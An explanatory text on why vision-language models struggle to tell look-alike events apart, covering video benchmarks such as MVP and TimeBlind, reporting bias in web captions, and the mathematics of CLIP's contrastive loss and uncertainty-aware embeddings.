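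One way to know which event a clip shows is to choose the event before filming. In *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017) gave crowd workers labels such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and asked them to film themselves acting these out. The 1,133 workers chose their own objects and supplied 108,499 clips of two to six seconds. The dataset, Something-Something, has 174 labels.

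The team expected that networks might recognise the object in one frame and predict the action from the position of the hand, the overall speed or the shaking of the camera. To prevent this, the team offered workers groups of similar actions to perform, which encouraged them to use the same object for each. Some groups include a real action and a pretended one, such as putting a cup behind a box and only pretending to leave it there. The hand moves in much the same way both times, so a network has to distinguish the two actions by where the cup ends up.

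*Precondition and Effect Reasoning for Action Recognition* (2021) lists the states before and after many of these actions. An object is open at first and closed at the end if someone closes it, but open both times if they only pretend to. A frame from the middle can fit either label, but the last frame shows which one is correct. Opening and closing are harder to tell apart in one respect, because they can contain the same frames in opposite order.

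Networks in 2017 often failed to make these distinctions. The lowest error rate was 88.5% on all 174 labels and 44.9% on ten broad, easy classes. Goyal and colleagues attribute some of the errors to overlapping labels. In *V-JEPA-LM* (November 2026), Kim, Kim and Choi reported that one of their models correctly answered 93.8% of multiple-choice questions from the dataset's second version. Multiple choice is an easier format, and the model had trained on other clips from the same dataset.

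Many video datasets lack such safeguards. In *Revealing Single Frame Bias for Video-and-Language Learning* (2022), researchers trained models on one random frame from each video at a time. The models did surprisingly well on popular datasets, even compared with models designed to follow changes over time. A good score on those datasets therefore doesn't show that a model can tell a jump from a fall.

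Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Index*, repeated this kind of test on a much larger scale. They audited 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks, usually with 300 questions from each, and withheld different parts of the video:

- With one frame, Gemini 3.5 Flash came within five percentage points of the full-video score on 8 of 78 benchmarks. Its median gain over a model that saw no picture at all was only 3.3 points.
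- With written captions of 32 separate frames and no pictures, Claude Opus 5 came within five points of the full-video score on 23 of the 78, and exceeded it on 9.
- With the frames in random order, models kept a median of 96% of their full-video accuracy on 51 benchmarks.
- Without any visual input, models came close to the full-video score on 35 of the 115 benchmarks.

The 96% partly reflects guessing. A model that scores 50% on four-option questions would still keep half that score if shuffling reduced it to random guessing. But some benchmarks fail at their stated purpose. Of 15 benchmarks whose creators said they tested reasoning about time, scores on six stayed above 90% of their original level after shuffling.

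The caption result matters most for look-alike events. The captioning model described each frame separately, without access to the question. If those descriptions are enough to answer a benchmark's questions, a model can do well on the benchmark without detecting anything that happened between frames.

### Nearly identical videos with opposite answers

In a stricter test, a model answers the same question about two videos that look almost the same. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a benchmark, MVP, with about 55,000 questions. Its videos come from nine sources and include first-person and third-person footage of everyday scenes, robots handling objects, and tests of intuitive physics. The two videos in each pair have opposite correct answers, and a model gets credit only if it answers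 both correctly.

This scoring rule penalises reliance on appearance. A model that guesses at random between two options gets both questions in a pair right 25% of the time. A model that uses only the objects and the background gives the same answer to both, so it gets about half of the individual questions right but scores zero on pairs. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model of the time scored 40.2%.

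*TimeBlind* (2026), by Li, Zhao and colleagues, adds a second question with the opposite answer, so a model has to get four answers right for each pair of videos. In one pair, a person shakes a cup in the first video and holds it still in the second. The benchmark has 600 pairs. Volunteers or staff filmed 57.7% of the videos for it, and the rest came from the internet or simulations.

 

| Viewer | MVP: both answers right | TimeBlind: all four answers right |
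|---|---|---|
| People | 92.9% | 98.2% |
| V-JEPA-LM, 4B and 8B versions | 58.1% | not tested |
| PLM-8B | 49.0% | 13.9% |
| Molmo2-8B | 43.4% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 41.8% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | not tested | 48.2% |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 46.3% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 6.3% |

The MVP scores for models come from Kim and colleagues' November 2026 tests, and the TimeBlind scores come from Li and colleagues' February 2026 tests. People score high on both benchmarks, which shows that the ambiguity is subtle and that the videos contain the answer. This is partly by design, since Li and colleagues kept a pair only if two reviewers approved every question and answer. Neither benchmark measures how models handle events that people can't tell apart.

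The scoring also greatly affects how capable a model appears. Gemini 3 Pro answered 76.2% of the individual TimeBlind questions correctly but got all four questions right for fewer than half of the video pairs. It and GPT-5 did worse when the videos differed in how an action unfolded, such as its speed or force, than when they showed different actions. The models received only one frame per second, which could miss a quick shake of a cup. But more frames or more reasoning time helped little, and GPT-5 gained 3.3 points.

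The open models rank differently on the two benchmarks. PLM-8B beats Molmo2-8B on MVP but scores less than half as much on TimeBlind, so success with one set of look-alike videos doesn't guarantee success with another. The table probably understates what the best current systems can do. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 date from 2025, and on the 840 hardest questions that Song and colleagues selected, Claude Opus 5 outscored every open model by more than 37 points.

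Playing a video backwards is an easy way to make a look-alike pair. In *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) reversed a video, and Qwen3-VL gave the same answer about a movement in it as before. Their benchmark, DyBench, contains 3,014 paired videos. The two videos in each pair differ in the direction of movement, the order of events, or whether someone performs or undoes an action.

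Kim and colleagues investigated why models miss such differences. An encoder like SigLIP processes each frame separately, so a reversed video produces the same embeddings in the opposite order. No single embedding contains the direction of time, so the language model has to infer it from the sequence. The encoder V-JEPA 2.1, trained without captions to predict hidden parts of videos, processes frames together and represents such changes.

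The team tested both encoders with 540 questions about relative speed, each with three possible answers. A simple classifier that read V-JEPA's output directly answered 86.7% correctly. A vision-language model built on the same encoder and trained on captions and ordinary questions answered 33.7% correctly, no better than guessing. The language model received the information about speed but did not use it. Kim and colleagues argue that a caption describes only a few features of a clip, so a model can match captions well while ignoring the rest.

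They then added clips that they had reversed, mirrored, sped up or otherwise altered, arranged so that the same scene appeared equally often with each answer. These clips made up about 6% of the training examples. The V-JEPA model's accuracy rose to 92.8%, while a SigLIP model with the same additions stayed near chance at that stage of training and reached 55.7% by the end. A model therefore needed both an encoder that represented the change and training examples it could not answer without noticing the change. This experiment used video captions, so it supports the same explanation for web pictures and alt text only by analogy.

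## What captions leave out

A news site reports a house fire and prints a photograph of a window full of flames. The caption is "The house on Mill Lane on Sunday night", and the alt text is "flames in a window at night". Both are true, and readers know from the headline that the house was burning. A model given the photograph with either text, but without the headline, could mistake the flames for a film on a television.

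People write captions for readers who can see the picture, so they reasonably leave out what it plainly shows and add what it can't show. *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task* (Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier, 2013) explains this using the work of the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in 1975 that people cooperate in conversation by following unspoken rules, which he called *maxims*. One maxim is to give as much information as the listener needs and no more.

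Hodosh and colleagues checked 100 random captions from a collection of one million Flickr photographs. They found that 67 gave information nobody could get from the picture, such as the name of a person or place, and that 23 only described a small detail or made a comment. One caption, apparently in the voice of a pet, reads "I don't chew up the couch and pee in the kitchen mama!" The collection's creators had already discarded most of the photographs they found because the captions were not descriptive enough.

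*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes captions, which accompany a picture, from *descriptions*, such as alt text, which replace it for people who cannot see it. Its dataset contains 96,918 Wikipedia images that have both. For a photograph in the article on bananas, the caption explains that Cavendish bananas are the main variety on the world market, while the alt text describes it as a grocery-store photo of several bunches of bananas. Across the dataset, captions contain more proper names, and descriptions contain more adjectives and common nouns.

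Training collections take the alt text, which is in principle more visual than the printed caption but is often missing or useless. Kreiss and colleagues estimated that about 91% of images on English Wikipedia had a printed caption in 2020 and only 6% had alt text, some of which was just the words "alt text". Site owners may also write alt text for search engines. Even a careful description can fail to identify the event, because its writer knows that a blind reader also hears the headline and the article.

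The critic Roland Barthes used the term *anchorage* for text that steers viewers towards one interpretation of an image, as *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* (2022) recounts. On a news page, the headline anchors the photograph, so the alt text doesn't have to. But the training record keeps the alt text and drops the headline.

Counting pairs whose picture and text clearly don't match does not reveal this loss. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, searched the captions of several collections for 4,029 concepts and used an image-tagging model to look for the same concepts in the pictures. The picture and text shared no concept in about 5% of pairs in LAION-400M, a forerunner of LAION-5B, and in 36% of pairs in a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs. The Mill Lane photograph and its alt text would count as a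 match, since both include flames and a window.

### One picture, several correct descriptions

The details a good description includes also depend on the page where the image appears. In *Context Matters for Image Descriptions for Accessibility*, Kreiss, Bennett and colleagues (2022) give the example of a park photograph with a gazebo in the centre and a sculpture in front. A detailed description of the gazebo suits the Wikipedia article on gazebos but is unhelpful in the article on sculpture.

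To measure this effect, the team paired 18 images with three Wikipedia articles each. A photograph of a church, for example, was paired with articles on building materials, roofs and the Christian cross. Crowd workers wrote 272 descriptions for these pairings, and 16 blind or low-vision people rated 68 of them. Their overall ratings depended about equally on how well they could imagine the picture and on how relevant the details were to the article. Sighted raters showed the same pattern.

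The team then compared the ratings with CLIPScore, which scores a description by the same CLIP similarity that dataset builders use to filter web pairs. CLIPScore was higher when descriptions belonged to their pictures, averaging 0.73 for the real pairs and 0.43 after the team shuffled them. But it had no significant correlation with either group's ratings of how good the descriptions were.

Kreiss and colleagues changed the score to reward descriptions that fit the article and capture what the picture adds to it. The score's correlation with overall ratings rose from 0.08 to 0.20 for blind participants and from 0.14 to 0.33 for sighted participants who had seen the picture. These correlations are still weak, but the improvement came from using the surrounding text.

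The page also affects a description's wording and detail, according to *Context-Aware Image Descriptions for Web Accessibility* (2024). The main picture on a shopping page deserves a full description, while a small thumbnail that is mainly a link may not, so the pictures with the fewest pixels may also have the least informative text.

A photograph of flames in a living room could appear on a shop's page as "electric fireplace, oak finish" and on a fire brigade's page as "how quickly a room can burn". Each writer includes what their own readers want to know.

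### Five relations between a picture and its caption

*Clue* (Alikhani, Sharma and colleagues, 2020) classifies captions by what they add to a picture. It defines five main relations, using an approach borrowed from linguistics, where researchers study how one sentence relates to the next. A caption can have several of these relations at once. The examples below are possible captions for the window full of flames.

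| Relation | What the text does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Visible | Describes what the picture recognisably shows | "Flames in a living-room window" |
| Subjective | Gives the writer's reaction or judgement | "A frightening sight" |
| Action | Describes a longer process of which the picture shows one moment | "Fire spreading through a living room" |
| Story | Gives the circumstances, such as background, an explanation or instructions | "We had moved out a week earlier" |
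| Meta | Lets the reader infer when, where or how someone took the picture | "View from across the street, 2019" |

The Visible and Meta examples would be just as true of a television, but the Action example, if true, rules out a television. Whether a Story caption identifies the event depends on which part of the story the writer tells.

Two linguistics students labelled 10,000 image-text pairs. Half came from Conceptual Captions, a Google collection of 3.3 million web pictures with alt text. The other half were captions that five leading models wrote for 1,000 other pictures in a 2019 competition. On 300 pairs that both students labelled, their agreement was 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

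About 65% of the web captions were Visible and 25% were Meta. Roughly a third therefore did not describe what the picture showed, even though Google had already filtered the collection. Google had also replaced names with general terms, which can remove context or produce nonsense such as "actor in retail at the mother". Alikhani and colleagues therefore could not study captions that name a person or product, and they suggest adding a further relation for such captions.

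The mix of relations varied by source. Captions from Getty Images were mostly Visible and Meta, while those from the *Daily Mail* were mostly Story and rarely Action. Since CLIP filtering favours text about visible things, it may keep Visible captions and discard Story ones, some of which explain the event. That would fit the high pass rate of stock photo sites, but nobody has measured pass rates for each relation.

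Of the models' captions, 59% were Meta, compared with 25% of the web captions. People who write "in the city" or "during a race" usually know where they were. A model trained on such captions learns that they often mention a place or an occasion, and may add one without evidence. Alikhani and colleagues call this *context hallucination*. About 7% of all web captions mentioned where the picture was taken, compared with 24% of all model captions. The share of captions irrelevant to the picture was 3% for the web captions and 17% for the models' captions.

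Not all of the 59% is invented. Most Meta labels described how someone took the picture, such as "close-up", which a model can often detect from the image. The two halves also used different pictures, which could explain some of the gap.

The team then trained a model that takes the desired relation as an extra input. When they asked for Visible captions, 80% of its captions were Visible, compared with 52% for the same type of model without that input. The share of Story captions fell from 51% to 16%. This reduces invented context, but does so by limiting captions to what the image shows.

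### Reporting bias

Written texts mention murder far more often than breathing, although everybody breathes. Researchers call this kind of gap between what happens and what people write down *reporting bias*. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, looked for it in image captions. Besides Grice's maxim about quantity, they drew on the maxims of truthfulness, relevance and clarity, and predicted that captions would rarely include four kinds of fact:

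- **Position.** For a cat to the left of a dog, most people write "a cat and a dog". "Left of" would suggest that the position matters, and it is unclear whether it means the viewer's left or the dog's.
- **Number.** "A group of cats" takes less effort than counting six cats, and few readers need the exact number.
- **Absence.** Nobody looks at a picture of a cat and a dog and writes that there are no parrots.
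- **Time.** If a boy is throwing a ball, it is too obvious to mention that the ball will fall. The writer may also not know what happened before.

Such facts can separate look-alike pairs. "Not a real fire", for example, states an absence, and "just after he slipped" states a time.

To find out how rare these facts are, Kamath and colleagues searched several collections for keywords such as "left of", "two", "not" and "before". They then read 100 matches for each kind of fact in each collection, to exclude phrases like "jeans under $25". The table gives the estimated share of texts that express each kind of fact.

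| Collection | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, alt text | 0.1% | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| COCO, captions by paid annotators | 3.7% | 10.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Training data of LLaVA-1.5, partly written by GPT-4 | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Training data of Molmo, including detailed human captions | 2.2% | 16.8% | 3.2% | 0.3% |

For comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. The estimates are rough because few of the 100 matches for some kinds of fact were genuine, and because the short keyword list omits words such as "behind" and "without", though it includes "under" and "not". The team sampled the data to check that it had not missed important words. The true shares could be several times higher, but they would still be small.

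### How models do on the missing facts

Kamath and colleagues adapted four existing benchmarks to test whether models struggle with the facts that captions omit:

- The position test has 412 pictures of two household objects, with one on, under, left of or right of the other.
- The number test has 507 web pictures of two to ten objects.
- The absence test has 800 pictures of single objects. The model chooses among four captions such as "a photo of a cup that is not red", only one of which is true.
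- The time test has 200 pictures. The model chooses between a caption that places the scene before an event and one that places it after.

People scored 100% on all four, by the team's estimate. These are some of the models' scores, in per cent:

| Model | Position | Number | Absence | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 26.0 | 60.0 | 13.2 | 59.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7 | 48.9 | 28.4 | 74.5 |
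| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6 | 83.8 | 41.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 90.9 | 22.2 | 95.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6 | 88.2 | 64.7 | 97.0 |
| Random guessing | 25.0 | 11.1 | 25.0 | 50.0 |

Kamath and colleagues report that the ten open models whose training data they could examine fell 54 points behind people on average. The six versions of CLIP were 64 points behind, while the four models from the LLaVA and Molmo families, which write their answers in text, were 40 points behind.

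CLIP did worse than guessing on absence because it ignored the word "not". It matched a picture of a red cup to "a cup that is not red" because the caption contains "cup" and "red". Its best result relative to guessing was on number, which is also the most common of the four kinds of fact in LAION. But the number test uses pictures from LAION, so CLIP's training data probably included some of them.

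Numbers appear more often in Molmo's training data than in LLaVA's, and Molmo counts better. This fits the theory but doesn't prove it, because the models differ in other ways. For instance, Molmo was also trained on examples that give objects' coordinates.

### What better instructions change

Kamath and colleagues had annotators caption the same 100 COCO pictures under four sets of instructions. With COCO's original instructions, 8 captions expressed position, 23 number, 2 absence and 2 time. Instructions written for LLaVA and Molmo, which ask for positions and counts, roughly doubled the figures for position and number, but at most 1 caption expressed time. When the team asked for all four kinds of information, 14 captions expressed position, 39 number, 52 absence and 44 time.

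People had therefore left these facts out because nobody asked for them, not because they were too hard to put into words. Asking for longer captions was not enough. When captions had to be at least 50 words long, position and number came up about twice as often, but none of 50 captions mentioned absence or time.

The team did not have the resources to collect a large training set this way. Instead, they trained LLaVA-1.5-13B further on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, the same share their instructions had produced. Its score on the number test rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after training on the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data, of which 6.9% involved counting. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions and answers, so the experiment tested a higher share of counting data, not the captions the instructions produced.

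Better instructions help when the ambiguity is subtle. When the answer isn't in the picture, annotators still have to guess.

### Whether more data can fill the gap

Kamath and colleagues argue that larger collections will not solve the problem. Writers omit these facts for reasons unrelated to the size of the web, so a larger collection repeats the omissions. A model would need an impractical amount of data or computation to learn from the few captions that include these facts.

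The instruction experiment is good evidence that omission is systematic, but what writers leave out depends on their purpose. A safety inspector, for example, routinely writes about what is missing. *Benchmarking MLLMs via Cognitive Expected Scene Graph for Safety-Critical Visual Negation Understanding* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a collection of 12,118 pictures of hazardous scenes with captions about what is missing or inadequate. One describes a man using an angle grinder without a protective guard or a face shield. GPT-4o listed the missing things, and people checked the final captions. Some captions still include claims that a photograph can't confirm, such as the grinder caption's statements that no fire extinguisher is nearby and that the man's clothes are not flame-resistant.

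Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained with translated captions from other languages. It did worse than the English-only version on three of the four tests and slightly better on the absence test. They conclude that speakers of all languages omit these facts. One model's scores can't establish this, since the team did not count how often the translated captions contained them.

Larger collections also appear to repeat the pattern. Udandarao and colleagues compared how often each concept occurs in four collections with between 3 million and 400 million pairs. The correlations between collections ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although the builders had chosen their data in very different ways. More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare. The concepts are mostly objects, scenes and activities, so the study supports the premise about omitted facts only indirectly.

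Even if captions repeatedly leave out position, the number that express it can be large. If their share stays constant, their number grows with the collection. Among LAION-5B's English pairs, 0.1% is still about 2.3 million captions that express position. Perhaps these rare captions together provide a substantial amount of information.

Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, tested how well this works for other rare content. They trained models on 1, 10 and 100 billion web pairs, using the same total computation for each. Going from 10 to 100 billion made no significant difference on standard tests. One model's error rate on ImageNet, for example, fell only from 25.6% to 24.9%. But another model correctly identified where photographs of household objects came from 41.7% of the time, up from 35.9%. Results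 also improved considerably for Telugu, which makes up less than 0.04% of the web.

Scattered examples of rare content can therefore help a model learn. However, these tests did not cover position, absence or time, which may be harder to learn this way. Kamath and colleagues point out that black shoes and a black horse have roughly the same colour, so each example of "black" helps with the others. Scenes captioned "before a game" and "before an exam" look nothing alike, so examples of "before" may help less with each other.

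The number of examples a model needs is the next difficulty. Udandarao and colleagues found that CLIP's accuracy on a concept rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of training pairs that contain it:

accuracy ≈ a + b log₁₀(n)

Here n is the number of pairs, and a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. If every tenfold increase in examples adds ten percentage points, a model needs 1,000 times as many to go from 60% to 90%. Larger models narrowed the gap between rare and common concepts somewhat.

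Kamath and colleagues looked for such trends in 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on between 80 million and 2 billion pairs. More computation steadily reduced errors on ImageNet but did not help with position or time, and it helped so little with absence that the error rate stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but so slowly that matching people would take several orders of magnitude more computation. The team acknowledges that these trends may not continue at much larger scales. LLaVA-1.5 is a partial exception, since its score on position rose from 37.6% to 61.7% when its size increased from 7 to 13 billion parameters.

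The rarity of captions with negation may not be the only reason models struggle with it. *Bi-MCQ* (2026) argues that the way training compares pictures with texts also contributes, because problems persisted after other researchers added captions with negation. *Not Just What's There* (2026) plots CLIP's text embeddings and shows that sentences such as "there is a woman" and "there is not a woman" lie close together but are partly separable, so the text encoder does register "not" to some extent. Kamath and colleagues offer a compatible explanation: CLIP can usually match a caption to its picture by the main objects alone, even when the caption includes a fact that captions usually leave out.

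Closed models such as GPT-4o and o1 score much higher. This would refute the argument if those models had learned from web captions alone, but their makers don't disclose the training data and may well have collected the missing facts on purpose. Size doesn't fully explain the scores either, since Qwen2-VL, with 7 billion parameters, beat the larger LLaVA-1.5-13B on every test and o1 on position. The argument therefore holds best for CLIP-type models trained on ordinary web captions, and we can conclude little from it about large models trained on carefully chosen data.

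More recent models still make mistakes on harder tests of the same skills. In *Show, Don't Tell* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 80% on counting and 43% on spatial relations, while people scored 100% and 89%. In *Spatial-IQ* (2026), which includes hidden objects, people's counting accuracy fell from 95.5% with four to eight objects to 69.1% with 26 or more. The average accuracy of six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, fell from 31.5% to 1.0%.

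*SpaceCast-Bench* (2026) asks models to predict spatial changes. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, scored 58.0%, while people scored 87.2%. Models trained specifically for spatial tasks did worse than general ones, so adding examples of a neglected skill does not guarantee that a model will learn to apply it in new tests. None of these three benchmarks varied the training captions, so they do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from reporting bias.

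## What training on matched pairs does with ambiguity

Training adjusts a model to lower its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the model was on a batch of examples. So whether a model learns to tell a burning house from a fire on a television depends on how a caption that fits both affects the loss. For CLIP, the answer can be derived exactly, but only for an ideal model with unlimited data.

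### The contrastive loss

Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, write out the loss that CLIP minimises. In slightly simpler notation, the loss for a batch of N image-text pairs is

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ) ) + ln( exp(sᵢᵢ) / Σₖ exp(sₖᵢ) ) ]

- sᵢₖ is the score of picture i with text k, which is their cosine similarity divided by τ.
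- τ, the *temperature*, is a positive number that the model learns along with everything else. A small τ magnifies differences in similarity.
- exp(s) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power s, which turns any score into a positive number.
- Σₖ adds up all N candidates in the batch, and Σᵢ adds up all N pairs.
- ln is the natural logarithm.

The first fraction is the probability the model assigns to the right text for picture i when it chooses among all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right picture for text i. A model that is certain and right every time has a loss of 0. A model that assigns equal probability to every option in one of CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs has a loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4.

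*Two Effects, One Trigger* (2024) points out that the loss pushes pictures away from texts that don't match them, but never directly away from other pictures. So the burning house and the television move apart only if some text fits one of them better than the other.

### The ideal score

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, derive the scores that would make this loss as low as possible:

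1. Take a picture x and N candidate captions. One really accompanied x, and p(c | x) is the probability that a picture like x comes with caption c. The others are random captions from the whole collection, where caption c has frequency p(c).
2. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a given candidate is the real caption equals its ratio p(c | x) / p(c), divided by the sum of these ratios over all candidates.
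3. The model's own probability has the same form, with exp(s) in place of the ratio. The loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, so exp(s) has to be proportional to the ratio.

Taking logarithms gives the ideal score:

s*(x, c) = ln[ p(c | x) / p(c) ] + constant

If CLIP were trained only to choose a text for each picture, the constant could differ between pictures. It is also trained to choose a picture for each text, so there is a single constant for the whole collection, as in the version Uesaka and colleagues state.

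The logarithm in this formula is the *pointwise mutual information* of the picture and the caption. It is positive if the caption accompanies such pictures more often than pictures in general, and negative if less often. Its average over all real pairs is the *mutual information*, which measures how much the captions reveal about the pictures. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, shows that the loss L cannot fall below ln N minus the mutual information, however good the model is. This limit is higher when the captions reveal less.

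In the ideal score, only p(c | x) depends on the picture. If two events receive the same captions in the same proportions, every caption scores the same with both, even if a person could see the difference at once. A model can still represent the difference, but doing so doesn't lower the loss.

### Real fires and training burns

Fire brigades sometimes set fire to empty houses for practice. Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of photographs of real house fires and training burns, and a careful viewer can tell them apart, perhaps because the training house has no furniture. All of the real fires and 90% of the training burns have the caption "firefighters at a burning house". The other 10% of the training burns have the caption "fire training exercise".

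Over the whole collection, the first caption then has a frequency of 95% and the second a frequency of 5%. With the constant set to zero, the four ideal scores are:

| Picture | Caption | Share of these pictures with the caption | Ideal score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fire | "firefighters at a burning house" | 100% | ln(1 / 0.95) = 0.051 |
| Real fire | "fire training exercise" | 0% | minus infinity |
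| Training burn | "firefighters at a burning house" | 90% | ln(0.9 / 0.95) = −0.054 |
| Training burn | "fire training exercise" | 10% | ln(0.1 / 0.05) = 0.693 |

The common caption barely separates the two events, since its scores for them differ by only 0.105. The difference for the rare caption is infinite in theory, but in a real model it can only be large and finite, because cosine similarity can't fall below −1.

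To get the mutual information, each score is multiplied by the frequency of its pair:

0.50 × 0.051 + 0.45 × (−0.054) + 0.05 × 0.693 ≈ 0.036

The unit is the *nat*, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms, so one bit is 0.693 nats. These captions carry about 5% of the 0.693 nats they would carry if they always named the event.

Nearly all of the 0.036 comes from the rare caption. The two terms for the common caption almost cancel out, contributing 0.001 together. Someone who reads "fire training exercise" knows the scene is an exercise, but reading "firefighters at a burning house" raises the probability of a real fire only from 50% to 52.6%.

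A CLIP filter could easily remove this evidence, because the picture hardly shows that the fire is an exercise. All the remaining pictures would then have the same caption, so the mutual information would be zero.

Even if the rare caption stays in the dataset, training does little to make the model learn from it. If such photographs make up one in 10,000 pairs, a model that treats both events as the same has an average loss only 0.0000036 nats above the minimum. The loss also doesn't specify which visible detail should distinguish the events, so a background cue that tends to appear with training burns would work as well as the missing furniture.

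An ideal model would nevertheless classify both events correctly. It would give a training burn a score of 0.693 with "fire training exercise" and −0.054 with the other caption. The rarer caption scores higher because the ideal score compares how often a caption occurs with an image to how often it occurs overall, and training burns get this caption twice as often as the average picture. If photographs of the two events looked identical, classification would fail because each photograph would get the two captions in the ratio 95 to 5, and all the scores would be zero.

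### Models that write captions

Most vision-language models learn to write text rather than to match it. For a picture x and a caption with the words w₁, w₂ and so on, the loss is

L = −Σₜ ln p(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Training penalizes the model on each word of a caption, and the penalty is larger when the model gave that word a lower probability based on the picture and the words before it. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each caption appears with pictures that look like the one shown. If 90% of pictures that look like a certain training burn are captioned "firefighters at a burning house" and 10% "fire training exercise", an ideal model would give the two captions those same probabilities.

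In this example, the two kinds of training reward the distinction equally. A caption writer that did not distinguish the events would predict 95% and 5% for both, and its average loss would again be 0.036 nats higher. But the ideal caption writer's most likely caption is "firefighters at a burning house" for both photographs, while an ideal CLIP model picks the right caption for each. If the caption writer instead sampled captions from its probabilities, it would label one training burn in ten correctly.

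The captioning model's probabilities contain more information than its most likely caption. Dividing the probability it gives each caption by that caption's overall frequency would recover the ratio in CLIP's ideal score.

*Generating Diverse and Meaningful Captions* (2018) used an older remedy, a penalty added during training. A separate image-search network scores how well the model's caption matches its own picture and another picture, chosen at random from the 1% most similar ones. The penalty applies if the caption matches the other picture better. If the network can't tell the two pictures apart at all, the penalty is zero and the model learns nothing from it.

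A captioning model can also improve without using the picture, by learning which words tend to follow which. In *What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, Ge, Li and Qiu (2026) trained small models (158 million to 1.04 billion parameters) without a vision encoder. To measure how much the models used the pictures, they replaced each picture with a plain grey one and checked how much the loss rose. As training went from 1 billion to 40 billion *tokens* (pieces of text or picture), one model's loss on scanned documents fell from 2.35 to 1.52 nats. But a grey picture never raised that loss by more than 0.11 nats, so almost all of the improvement came from learning patterns in the language.

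Captions depended more on the picture, which lowered the loss by 18% to 25% compared with the grey image. Most of the loss still came from uncertainty about wording, and a falling loss is weak evidence that a model has learned to detect a particular visual difference.

### Captions that fit several pictures

The caption "a train" fits every photograph of a train, but contrastive training counts only one picture in the batch as its match. If three pictures in the batch fit a caption equally well, a model does best by giving each a probability of one third. The loss for that caption is then ln 3, about 1.10, and training pushes the caption away from the other two pictures, even though it describes them correctly.

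A picture can have several correct captions, and a caption can fit several pictures, so the relation between pictures and texts is *many-to-many*. According to a count cited in *Probabilistic Language-Image Pre-training* (Chun, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the COCO dataset marks more than 80% of the valid matches between pictures and captions as mismatches.

Chun and colleagues argue that one point per caption can't represent this ambiguity. If three similar pictures show a train beside a station and the caption is paired with only one of them, the best compromise is to put the caption at some distance from all three. When they plotted the embeddings of an ordinary CLIP-type model, "Train station" was in a place unrelated to the train pictures.

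Their model, ProLIP, represents each picture and text as a region instead of a point. Each gets a list of averages, μ, which says where the region is, and a list of variances, which says how far it spreads. An extra input token, whose output gives the variances, makes this possible with almost no additional parameters. The match between a picture v and a text t depends on

μᵥ · μₜ − ½ (sum of the variances of v and t)

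A model can assign a vague caption large variances, which lower the caption's score with every picture, including its own. The lower scores reduce the penalty for the many pictures that the caption describes but that training counts as mismatches.

This training alone often produced variances that made no sense to people, so the team added a second loss. This loss trains the region of a text to contain the region of its picture, and the region of a picture or text with 75% of its pieces hidden to contain the region of the complete version.

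The resulting variances mostly fit intuition, with texts more uncertain than pictures and short texts more uncertain than long ones. When the team erased a picture's background, its ProLIP embedding stayed near the original and its uncertainty rose from 0.109 to 0.117, while its embedding in the ordinary model moved far away. ProLIP reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 73.5% for a CLIP model of the same type that had processed as many training examples.

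A measure of vagueness could help a system decide when to withhold an answer, but it does not identify which event happened. ProLIP learns from the same captions as CLIP. If real fires and training burns all had the caption "firefighters at a burning house", ProLIP's loss would not train it to separate them any more than CLIP's would.

Uesaka and colleagues propose instead representing each picture or text as a set of several weighted points. Their example is the caption "a photo of dogs", which should match every picture that "a photo of poodles" matches and many others.

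Stuart and Wolf (2026), in *Expressivity In Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that CLIP's design, with one encoder for each kind of input, can approximate any relation between pictures and texts as closely as desired. Their proof allows networks and embeddings of any size and does not address learning from limited data. The result seems to contradict the claim that single points are not enough, but Chun and colleagues are concerned with models of a practical size.

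With unlimited data, the wrongly marked mismatches also stop being a problem, because the ideal score already accounts for them. A caption that fits one picture in 100, and is equally likely for each of those, has an ideal score of ln 100, or 4.6, compared with 13.8 for a caption that fits one picture in a million. The vague caption should score lower, but a real model has difficulty learning how much lower because its training batches mark most valid matches as wrong.

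Stuart and Wolf found that the usual extension of CLIP to three or more kinds of data, such as pictures, texts and depth maps, can't represent every relation among all of them. It adds up the scores for each pair, so it may miss an event that only a combination of picture and sensor reading identifies. Adding one learned list of weights removes this limit.
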